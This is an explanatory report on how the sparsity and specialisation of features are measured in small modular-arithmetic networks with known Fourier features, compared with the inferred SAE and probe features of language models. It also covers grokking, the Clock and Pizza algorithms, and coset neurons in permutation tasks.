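# Known features in small algorithmic networks and inferred features in language models: can their sparsity be compared?

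## What is being compared when a small network and a language model are scored for sparsity?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Much of it concerns features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally and can use in later computation, such as that a sentence is in French or that two numbers add up to seven. Researchers often want to know how sparse a network's features are, meaning how few of them are in use, and how specialised its parts are, meaning how far a single part serves a single feature. They have studied this in tiny networks trained on one arithmetic task, where the mathematics of the task suggests what the features should be. They have also studied it in language models, the networks behind chatbots, for which nobody has a list of features in advance. The resulting numbers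 have the same names in both cases, so readers may be inclined to compare them directly.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each number is the activation of one neuron, so a layer of d neurons represents each input as a point in a d-dimensional space. Individual neurons tend to respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Many researchers therefore look for features as directions in the space instead of as single neurons, and measure a feature's strength on a given input by how far the activations extend along its direction. The survey describes the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and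 fails in others.

Directions can also represent more features than neurons can. A d-dimensional space has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between features whose directions overlap. This interference is tolerable if most features are inactive most of the time. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with mixed responses can arise without it.

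This report often refers to two tools for finding features. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a concept chosen in advance from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. The list is called the SAE's dictionary, and each entry, together with its activation, is called a latent.

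### A network that adds on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers, a and b, and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Sums wrap around as on a clock face, so when p is 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a miniature of the architecture used in language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got the training pairs right but nearly all the others wrong. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

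They then worked out what the grown network was doing. It places each number on several circles at once. A Fourier frequency is a whole number k that labels the pair of waves cos(2πkx/p) and sin(2πkx/p) over the inputs x; at k = 1 the numbers from 0 to 112 go once round the circle, and at k = 14 they go round fourteen times. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which the network does with a school identity:

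cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), where w = 2πk/p.

For every candidate answer c, the last step computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. With a single frequency w, some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network adds the cosines for several frequencies, which all peak together only at the correct answer.

For p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, because k and 113 − k give the same waves up to a sign. The network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered relied on five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The output layer reads them from 512 neurons along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency.

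### A score needs a list

A statement such as "this network uses few features" depends on a list of features that it doesn't name. The sparsity score is therefore a function S(N, F), where N is the network and F is the list of features to count, and it is undefined without F.

For modular addition, F can be written down before anyone trains a network. It consists of the frequencies 1 to (p − 1)/2, and it would be the same for a network that failed to learn the task. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) scores neurons against the whole space of functions that depend only on a + b and average to zero. That space has p − 1 dimensions, so for p = 113 it has 112, a cosine and a sine for each of the 56 frequencies. Identifying the five key frequencies does require looking inside the network, so that shorter list is partly an empirical finding, although the full list it is drawn from is not.

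For a language model, the score is instead S(N, F̂(A, θ)), where A is the activations of N and F̂ is the procedure that fits a list of features to them under settings θ, such as the dictionary size and random seed. The researcher then scores the same activations against the list fitted to them. If two language models get different scores, the models may differ or the fits may, and the scores alone don't show which. Even if everyone agreed on a formula for S, a language model's score would still depend on the fit, unlike a small network's.

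It helps to distinguish three sorts of list by where they come from.

A planted list consists of features that the experimenter put there. The clearest cases involve no trained network. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 chosen directions in a 768-dimensional space. For each sample, a random process decides which features are on and how strongly, and the activation is the sum of their directions. The true features are known with certainty because the data were generated from them. However, the data are less realistic because they are constructed to fit the picture of features as directions.

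A derived list comes from the mathematics of the task. The standard example is the frequencies, which nobody inserted into the network. The mathematics shows that waves of this kind would solve the task, but it takes experiments to show that a particular network uses them. Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the network's output one at a time, and found that removing any of the five key ones made performance much worse, while removing any other did no harm. A derived list is known in a weaker sense than a planted one, because someone has to check it for each network and the check can fail. In this report, known features are those on either planted or derived lists.

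A language model's features can only be inferred. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso name the lack of any ground truth about these features as a key obstacle to improving SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that researchers using synthetic data can compare a learned dictionary with the one that generated the data, whereas those studying language models have to validate the interpretations they propose. The fitting procedure also doesn't produce a unique list of features. According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their features, and the survey advises researchers to present a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

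For scoring sparsity, a probe's features count as inferred, although a person names the concept before the probe is fitted, which makes it resemble a test against a known list. The direction still comes from the activations, the list contains only concepts somebody thought to test, and a probe can succeed on information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

For the same activations, measured sparsity can depend heavily on which list of features is used. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, planted features that systematically occurred together and trained 200 SAEs on the resulting data. Every SAE reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the learned codes were about ten times denser than the true ones. The setting was small and deliberately hard, so the factor of ten is no guide to language models, but the result shows that an SAE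 can fit the activations well and still give the wrong sparsity.

### Few in the whole network, or few on each input

Even with an agreed list of features, "few features in use" can mean few in the whole network or few on each input. A modular addition network uses only a few features in total, but it uses all of them on every input.

The network with five key frequencies uses 5 of the 56 possible frequencies overall, about 9%, and researchers call it sparse in that sense. But all five are active on every single input. The wave cos(2πkx/p) is zero only if 4kx equals p times an odd number. This can't happen for a prime p above 2, because 4kx is even and an odd prime times an odd number is odd. For p = 113, the cosine never gets closer to zero than about 0.014, and where it is that small the matching sine is almost 1 or −1. The squares of the cosine and sine add up to one, so the pair always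 has length 1. The same holds after the addition, with a + b in place of x.

The network is sparse overall because it uses only five frequencies, but within those five it is dense, since all of them are active on each of the 12,769 inputs. If the cosines and sines are counted separately, all ten waves are non-zero except when a + b leaves remainder 0, where the five sines are zero. On average, 9.96 of the ten waves are non-zero. These counts are for ideal waves, but the trained network is close to them. Nanda and colleagues found that the ideal waves account for more than 90% of the variance along each of the ten directions.

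SAEs are designed for the reverse. Their standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input, so a dictionary can have many thousands of latents in regular use and still count as very sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their artificial data with the same pattern. An average sample contains 34 active features out of 16,384, or 0.2%, although any of the 16,384 can appear.

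The ambiguity is older than either kind of network, and it came into the field from neuroscience. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, called a visual code sparse when the histogram of its responses to natural scenes has high kurtosis, that is, a tall peak and long tails. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* speaks instead of a small proportion of neurons being active, and mentions that rival definitions have led to controversy over which codes deserve the name. Neuroscientists now usually separate population sparseness (few units respond to one stimulus) from lifetime sparseness (one unit responds to few stimuli). These two are distinct and, as *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images* points out, not always related in an obvious way. One formula serves for both, here as it appears in *Bidirectional generative adversarial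 representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*:

S = [1 − (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n).

The rᵢ are the responses of n units to one stimulus for population sparseness, and of one unit to n stimuli for lifetime sparseness. A value of 0 means all the responses are equal, and a value near 1 means only a few are large.

To apply the formula to the five-frequency network, let rᵢ be the strength of frequency i on one input, and suppose for simplicity that the key frequencies are equally strong. Population sparseness is exactly 0 when scored against the list of five, and 51/55, or 0.93, when scored against the menu of 56, which adds 51 zeros. The network and the input are the same in both calculations. The higher score reflects the 51 frequencies that the network never uses on any input, so what looks like a per-input score depends on a fact about the whole network. Lifetime sparseness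 is less sensitive to the choice of list. A key frequency has the same strength on every input, so it scores 0 under either list, whereas a latent that fires with equal strength on 0.2% of inputs scores about 0.998.

The difference also affects whether SAEs can be expected to work. They rest on the hope, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, that only a few features are active on each token (a word or piece of a word). According to the same text, if two true features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The key frequencies always occur together, so the pattern of which features are on or off carries no information. Their values vary differently from input to input, so some other assumption might separate them. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025)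 suspect that something similar happens in networks that sort or reverse sequences. These networks did not use superposition even under forced compression, probably because their features have to be active across inputs and the interference would be ruinous.

### Specialisation

Specialisation is the degree to which a single unit, whether a neuron or a latent, represents only one feature. Neither sense of sparsity determines how specialised a unit is.

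The neurons in the modular addition network are quite specialised. Nanda and colleagues found that a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in each of 433 of its 512 neurons; 44 of those neurons belonged to frequency 14. *Assign and Add* (2026), which studies a network that combines variable assignment with modular addition, showed one neuron whose input signal almost perfectly matched the predicted pattern for frequency 11. If someone rotated the modular addition network's 512 activations so that each new coordinate mixed all the old ones, and adjusted the next layer to undo the rotation, the network would give the same answers with the same five frequencies. All five would still be active on every input, so neither sparsity count would change, but most of the specialisation would be lost.

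Measuring specialisation is circular when the list of features is inferred. If a language model's features are defined as the latents of an SAE, every latent serves exactly one feature, itself, so its perfect score is uninformative. Researchers therefore use an outside standard, usually a description in words. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat such a description as a hypothesis to be tested on examples that were not used to write it, including near misses that should not activate the latent. The score for a latent in a language model then measures how well it fits a sentence written by a person or another model, whereas the score for a neuron in a modular addition network measures how well it fits a wave.

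## How is sparsity measured when the features are known to be Fourier frequencies?

To measure how sparse a modular addition network is in terms of its Fourier frequencies, a researcher has to know where in the network to look for them. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered helps, because each stage should produce waves of a particular form in the weights and activations.

### The algorithm, stage by stage

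The network takes two numbers, a and b, and gives each candidate answer c a score, called a logit. Its answer is the candidate with the highest logit. As before, w is 2πk/p, where k is a key frequency.

The first step is the embedding, a table that turns each number into a list of activations, 128 of them in Nanda's network. These lists represent the circles described earlier as cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for b.

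Next the network adds the angles. The identities for the cosine and sine of a sum contain products of waves in a and waves in b. Adding activations can't produce these products, but squaring a sum can, since (cos(wa) + cos(wb))² contains the term 2 cos(wa) cos(wb). Neurons in these networks usually apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, and it can serve the same purpose as squaring. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, using a network with one hidden layer and p = 23. After training, they replaced the ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the square or the absolute value, which give the same output for x and −x, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x or x³. In a transformer, attention also produces products, because it multiplies activations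 by weights that depend on the inputs.

The output layer then compares the summed angle with each candidate:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the layer can store them as weights. Adding up the frequencies gives

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where αₖ is the strength of frequency k. With only five fitted strengths, this formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits of Nanda's network, which number 113³, or about 1.4 million.

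The earlier example, where 100 + 20 gives 7, shows why the network needs several frequencies. At frequency 14, the cosine is 1 for the answer 7 and 0.998 for the answer 15, so the two are hard to tell apart. At frequency 35, the cosine for 15 is −0.990. If all five key frequencies have equal strength, the cosines add up to 5 for 7 and about 1.4 for 15.

### From weights to frequencies

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any list of p numbers as a sum of waves. For p = 113 it uses a constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines, as many terms as the list has entries, so it loses no information. Suppose u(x) is the weight through which a neuron receives the number x. The neuron's power at frequency k is

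s(k) = [Σₓ u(x) cos(2πkx/p)]² + [Σₓ u(x) sin(2πkx/p)]².

The power is the sum of the two parts' squares, so it doesn't depend on the wave's phase, which is where along the list the wave peaks. Dividing each s(k) by the total over all 56 frequencies gives shares q₁ to q₅₆, which add up to one. For a whole embedding, researchers sum s(k) over its columns before dividing. A neuron's activation depends on both a and b, so they put its activations in a 113-by-113 table and apply the transform along one side and then the other.

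The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, and a researcher can run it on every one of them, so an average over inputs has no sampling error. Averages over a language model's inputs always come from a sample of text. A score computed from the weights requires no inputs. The remaining uncertainty comes from training, because another run from a different random start might give a different score, and some published scores come from a single run.

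### Four scores for one neuron

The simplest score is the largest q, which is the share of energy at the strongest frequency. A similar score is the sum of the largest few shares, usually five.

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) uses all the shares:

IPR = Σₖ qₖ².

This measure is 1 when one frequency has all the power and 1/n when n frequencies share it equally. Its reciprocal is therefore an effective number of frequencies.

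The Gini coefficient, familiar as a measure of income inequality, requires sorting the shares from smallest to largest, q₍₁₎ to q₍ₙ₎:

G = 1 − (2/n) Σᵢ q₍ᵢ₎ (n − i + ½).

It is 0 when all shares are equal and reaches 1 − 1/n, or 0.982 for n = 56, when one frequency has everything.

The table compares two imaginary neurons in a network with p = 113. One splits its power over three frequencies in shares of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the other splits it equally over five. The last column gives the average for a neuron whose weights are independent Gaussian noise.

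| Score | Shares 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Five shares of 0.20 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the top frequency | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Energy in the top five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| IPR | 0.815 | 0.20 | 0.035 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.977 | 0.911 | 0.49 |

The two neurons have very different IPRs, equivalent to about 1.2 effective frequencies for one and 5 for the other. Their Gini coefficients are almost the same, and the top five frequencies hold all the energy in both. The Gini coefficient is high for both because it mostly reflects the frequencies that a neuron doesn't use, 53 of the 56 in one case and 51 in the other. It also depends on how many frequencies are available. With p = 11 there are only five, and the same two neurons would have Gini coefficients of 0.74 and 0, while their IPRs wouldn't change. IPR or the top share is therefore better for measuring specialisation,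 while the Gini coefficient is better suited to checking whether most of the available frequencies are unused.

The four scores describe how a neuron or a layer divides its weights among frequencies, not how few features are active on a given input. A key frequency is active on every input.

### Conventions that change the number

Scores with the same name can be computed differently. Some researchers compute IPR over the individual terms of the transform instead of over frequencies, which splits the power of a single frequency between two terms. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) uses this version, in which a neuron with exactly one frequency scores 1/2 and unstructured weights score 0.02 to 0.03. The 0.90 neuron would score 0.41. Nanda and colleagues computed the Gini coefficient from the sizes of the Fourier components, which are square roots of power.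 This lowers the 0.90 neuron's score from 0.977 to 0.965 and leaves the five-way neuron's at 0.911, so the two scores are even closer.

The baseline for "no structure" also changes. A single random neuron has a Gini coefficient of about 0.49, but summing over the many columns of a random matrix evens out the frequencies, so *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) reports a coefficient near zero for randomly initialised weights.

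The measured sparsity depends most on the choice of waves. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Its embedding looks dense in the ordinary Fourier basis, where the Gini coefficient is 0.071 and no frequency seems to stand out. Multiplication turns into addition if each number is relabelled by its discrete logarithm (the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number). After this relabelling, the same embedding has four clear peaks and a Gini coefficient of 0.579.

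Even for addition, a neuron's input weights may not follow a smooth wave. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) finds that ReLU networks learn input weights close to square waves, which jump between two values. A square wave with frequency k also contains weaker waves at 3k, 5k and so on. Its top share is about 0.81 and its IPR about 0.67, so it scores as less specialised than a smooth wave, even though it repeats at a single rate.

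### How specialised the neurons are

*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether networks that generalise late learn different features from networks that improve steadily. The networks had one hidden layer and were trained on 70% of the pairs for p = 113. Only the size of the initial weights varied, since large ones produce grokking. The mean IPR was 0.43 for grokked networks and 0.53 for steadily trained ones. This version of the IPR counts sine and cosine terms separately, so a neuron with one frequency split evenly between the two scores 1/2. Both means are therefore close to what single-frequency neurons would give, and the paper concludes that the two kinds of training produce the same features. A mean above 1/2 is possible only if some neurons have unequal sine and cosine terms, so part of the gap between the means may come from phase, which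 is unrelated to how many frequencies a neuron has.

The same experiments show that a network can have sparse weights without sparse frequencies. With stronger weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) and small initial weights, deleting 95% of a network's weights reduced accuracy by 5%. But the mean IPR in this regime was lower by nearly a factor of ten, because the neurons had largely lost their single frequencies.

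He and colleagues explain how single-frequency neurons arise. A neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. Let α and β be the sizes of one frequency in the neuron's input and output weights, and let D be the mismatch between the phases of the two waves. Early in training, when the weights are small,

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D,

while D itself shrinks towards zero. Each frequency grows without interference from the others, and the larger it is, the faster it grows. The one that starts out largest and best aligned soon dwarfs the rest. The authors compare this to a lottery in which the starting weights are the tickets. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such an analysis presupposes the Fourier basis, and looks for the origin of the waves in the statistics of the training data instead.

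The lottery explains why each neuron specialises in one frequency, but not why a whole network uses only a few. In the network with p = 23, each of the 512 neurons specialised in one frequency, and together they covered all 11, as expected if each neuron's frequency is drawn independently. Nanda's transformer also had 512 neurons, and independent draws would almost certainly have covered all 56 available frequencies. It ended up with five, so something else must have reduced the number.

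A network's neurons can become more specialised while the network as a whole becomes less sparse. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31, which has 15 frequencies. Under ordinary training, about 154 neurons in the first layer did effective work, judging by the size of their outgoing weights. When they rescaled the learning signal so that every neuron received the same amount, that number rose to 254, and the mean share at a neuron's top frequency rose from 0.667 to 0.884. But the second network depended on more frequencies. With only its six strongest input frequencies kept, it answered 69% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 86% for the ordinarily trained network.

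### How many frequencies a whole network uses

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) compared the embeddings of three networks trained on addition modulo 97. Five frequencies held 98.5% of the energy in a transformer, but only 74.7% and 75.6% in two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of neurons without attention. All three embeddings are sparse by this measure, since any five frequencies would hold about 10% if the energy were spread evenly. Manir and Rupa suggest that attention promotes sparsity.

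The size of that gap is open to doubt because each figure comes from one run, and the transformer and the MLPs were trained with different optimisers. The transformer's 98.5% also includes the energy of frequency 0, the constant term, as one of its top five frequencies. That term is the same for every number, so it can't help to tell them apart.

A network can also be sparse overall without attention. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on addition modulo 113. The network reads its inputs one at a time and has no attention. Most of the energy at every stage lay in six frequencies.

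| Network | Frequencies available | Frequencies in use | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Nanda and colleagues | 56 | 5 (3 or 4 in four other runs) | Visible size in the output weights |
| Recurrent network, Rangamani | 56 | 6 (6 to 8 across runs) | Visible size at every stage |
| Transformer, Mehendale and Chopra | 48 | 4.2 on average | Hold 90% of embedding power |
| MLP, Mehendale and Chopra | 48 | 45.2 on average | Hold 99% of first-layer power |
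| MLP, Sager and colleagues | 15 | 6.7 on average | Recover 95% of full accuracy |
| MLP, He and colleagues | 11 | 11 | Main frequency of some neuron |

The different counting rules can't account for a difference between 4 and 45, although a 99% threshold will always give a higher count than a 90% one. Mehendale and Chopra attribute the contrast mainly to architecture. In their transformer, the embedding has already confined the neurons' inputs to a few directions, whereas their MLP reads a and b directly, with a separate input for every number. If they are right, a learned embedding might matter more than attention. That would fit the recurrent network, which has a learned embedding, and Manir and Rupa's MLPs, which also have one and fall in between. None of these experiments changed the embedding alone, so this is a guess.

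The number of frequencies a network uses also depends partly on its training objective. Mehendale and Chopra trained the MLP in the table to output exactly 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others. This target contains every frequency equally, and leaving out a single one changes the output by √(2/97), or about 14%. A network trained with cross-entropy, the usual objective for classifiers, only has to make the correct logit larger than the rest, and a few frequencies are enough for that.

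### Keeping and removing frequencies

A network may not use every frequency that has power in its weights. The embedding of Nanda's transformer has noticeable power at six frequencies, but later stages use only five. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports a starker example in models trained on text. A recurrent model's number embeddings had more Fourier power at period 10 than those of a transformer trained on the same data, yet a probe could not predict a number's last digit from the recurrent model's embeddings better than chance.

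Removing frequencies tests more directly which ones the network uses. Nanda and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to the logits and defined two measures. For restricted loss, they keep the key frequencies and the constant term, set everything else to zero, and measure the network's error. For excluded loss, they remove only the key frequencies and measure the error on the training pairs. If the network has only memorised those pairs, removing a few frequencies should raise its error slightly, because memorised answers are spread over all frequencies.

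Removing everything except the key frequencies from the finished network lowered its loss by 70%, from an already small 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the other frequencies contributed only noise. In four other runs, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.7, so without the key frequencies these networks gave wrong answers with high confidence.

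Rangamani's recurrent network at first seems to behave differently. Removing any one of its six frequencies left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing them cumulatively gave this sequence:

| Frequencies removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 87.3% | 28.3% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

In Nanda's transformer, by contrast, removing any single key frequency clearly raised the loss. The two results are compatible because accuracy depends only on whether the correct logit is still the largest, while loss also depends on the size of its lead over the wrong answers. A network can lose most of that lead without making a mistake. Measured by accuracy, the recurrent network needs only four of its six frequencies. Researchers who count the frequencies a network "uses" should therefore state how they measured this.

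These tests also need a control in which the frequencies are chosen at random. When Sager and colleagues kept the ten strongest of the 15 frequencies in their ordinarily trained network, accuracy was 100%, but keeping ten at random still gave 76%. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected frequencies are special when the selection includes most of them. The difference was larger when they kept only four frequencies, with 57% accuracy for the strongest four and 21% for a random four.

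### What the scores do during training

The scores don't all change at the same time. In Nanda's network, restricted loss began to fall after about 1,400 passes through the data, but the Gini coefficient rose sharply only after about 9,400. Between those points, the Fourier mechanism was forming while the weights that stored memorised answers were still in place. Restricted loss excludes the effect of those weights, but the Gini coefficient includes them, so it stays low until weight decay removes them. A researcher who relied on the Gini coefficient would therefore date the mechanism thousands of passes too late. Restricted loss detects it earlier, but calculating it requires the list of key frequencies from the finished network.

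*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* introduces a measure that doesn't need that list. Let H be a table of hidden activations with a row for each input pair and a column for each neuron. The Fourier fraction is

A_H = ‖P H‖² / ‖C H‖²,

where C subtracts each neuron's mean, and P averages each neuron over all pairs with the same sum before subtracting the mean. In words, it is the share of the variation in hidden activations that depends only on a + b. It measures how well the features suit the task, and not how few there are: a layer could score 1 with a single frequency or with all of them.

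In 20 runs with p = 31, the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 over a stretch of training in which the loss varied by less than 8%. Accuracy on unseen pairs went from zero to between 92% and 98% over the same stretch. A final value of 0.12 looks small, but the scale is deceptive. A random function of a and b would average 1/(p + 1), or 0.03, and even an ideal network made of squaring neurons scores only 2/5. The reason is in the square itself:

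(cos(wa) + cos(wb))² = 1 + ½ cos(2wa) + ½ cos(2wb) + cos(w(a + b)) + cos(w(a − b)).

The variation due to each wave is proportional to its squared coefficient, which gives ¼, ¼, 1 and 1. One of these four waves depends on a + b alone, and it accounts for 1/2.5, or 40%, of the total. The other three are by-products that the output layer must cancel.

IPR can rise even when a network is not about to generalise. Mehendale and Chopra tracked it in transformers and MLPs and found that it rose before the networks grokked. But it also rose in all seven transformers that memorised their training pairs and never generalised, and in five MLPs trained on shuffled answers, where there was no rule to learn.

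## How certain are the known features of a modular addition network?

Researchers who score a modular addition network against Fourier frequencies treat those frequencies as ground truth. This involves three claims that rest on different evidence. Fourier waves can always describe the network's weights, as a matter of mathematics. Researchers have to measure which waves a particular network uses. Their account of the algorithm that combines the waves into an answer is an interpretation, and they have disagreed about it since 2023.

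### What mathematics settles and what it leaves open

The Fourier basis can reproduce any list of 113 numbers, including random ones, so it can't be wrong and isn't evidence about any network. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the Fourier transform as a change of basis like any other. The discovery was that one or two Fourier waves are enough to describe each trained neuron, which could have turned out to be false.

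The task doesn't dictate which waves a network uses. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and an odd prime p. The neurons can have any non-zero frequencies, even all the same one, and each neuron's phases can be random. If the output weights match those phases, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

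The frequencies a network learns therefore depend on incidental details of training, so a list of key frequencies describes one trained network. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found that networks with the same data and architecture learned different frequencies when only the random seed changed. *The Order Is The Message* (2026), which used a modulus of 9973, found that the order of the training examples can matter too. Sorting the examples with a stride of 99 produced a network with 40 strong frequencies, and the 14 strongest were all harmonics of 101, the frequency that corresponds to that stride. A fixed random order produced 39 strong frequencies, but they had no relation to 101.

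### Clock and Pizza

In the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described, the network multiplies waves in order to add angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the Clock, and argue that some networks do something else. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply. The other had attention fixed at constant values, which can only average. Both placed the numbers on circles, but the network with constant attention seemed to work with the midpoint between two points on a circle:

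½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The right-hand side shows that the midpoint lies on a line through the centre. The line's direction depends on a + b, and the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on a − b. All pairs with the same answer share a line, and the area nearest to each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza. The network only has to work out which slices contain the midpoint. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons produce easily, instead of multiplication. The two algorithms give candidate c these logits at each frequency:

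Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is a weakness because it is close to zero when two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both midpoints fall at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. With p = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but at frequency 1 the factor is only 0.03 for numbers 29 apart. Other frequencies put other pairs nearly opposite, so adding circles can help with the pairs that one circle handles badly. A single circle gave 32.8% accuracy, and the network's three main circles together gave 99.7%.

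Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. Averaging the embeddings treats them alike. The score was 99.4% with constant attention and 33.4% with ordinary attention. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It was 0.17 with constant attention, where the logit depended heavily on a − b, and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

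*The Clock and the Pizza* also fitted the Pizza and Clock formulas to single circles of the constant-attention network. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75% because it contains the right frequency. High explained variance can therefore confirm a frequency even when the formula describes the wrong algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms. They studied the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency together, before the ReLU. Each neuron receives approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are its phases. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the inputs depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, so they fill a two-dimensional disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases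 are unrelated, the inputs form a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface, in four-dimensional space. The Clock's circle can't arise in either case.

Researchers later examined one frequency in each of the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in both, so the supposed Clock network had the disc expected of a Pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed similar phases under both kinds of attention. A torus appeared instead in MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side rather than added together.

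This is good evidence that the Clock doesn't describe what enters the neurons, but weaker evidence that attention makes no difference. Gradient symmetricity sometimes failed to distinguish individual networks, but its distribution differed strongly between the two kinds of attention. Some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contained an extra wave in a + b, which averaging can't produce. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as attention doing a little multiplication. The number of frequencies is the same on either reading, but each frequency takes up two directions on a disc and four on a torus.

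### Representations and cosets

The same kind of dispute arose over a harder task, composing permutations. The network is given two shuffles of five items and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five items have 120 possible shuffles, and the result can depend on which of the two is done first.

Chughtai and colleagues explain such networks through representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying matrices corresponds to composing shuffles, and it is irreducible if it doesn't break down into smaller representations. For modular addition, the non-trivial irreducible representations are rotations by 2πkx/p, one for each frequency k, so the Fourier frequencies are a special case. In the algorithm they propose, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them and then multiplies by the inverse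 of the matrix for each candidate c. The sum of the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix is largest for the correct candidate. For rotations, this sum is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's logit.

In the main network, two of the six non-trivial irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the product matrix of one of them from the neurons raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

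Stander and colleagues copied this set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional representation that tracks whether a shuffle is even or odd. They propose that the neurons detect cosets, which are equal-sized sets of shuffles that share a property, such as putting item 1 in position 5. In one of their examples, each of the two input shuffles contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to a neuron, depending on its coset. The contributions sum to zero if and only if the combined shuffle has the property, so whenever the neuron is active, the combined shuffle lacks it. Neurons for all 25 pairings of items and positions can identify the answer by elimination.

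Over 99.2% of neurons in 228 networks showed some concentration on cosets. Stander and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, so that a neuron output zero only when its contributions cancelled. The loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They had expected the loss to fall, but the representation account gives no reason why it should.

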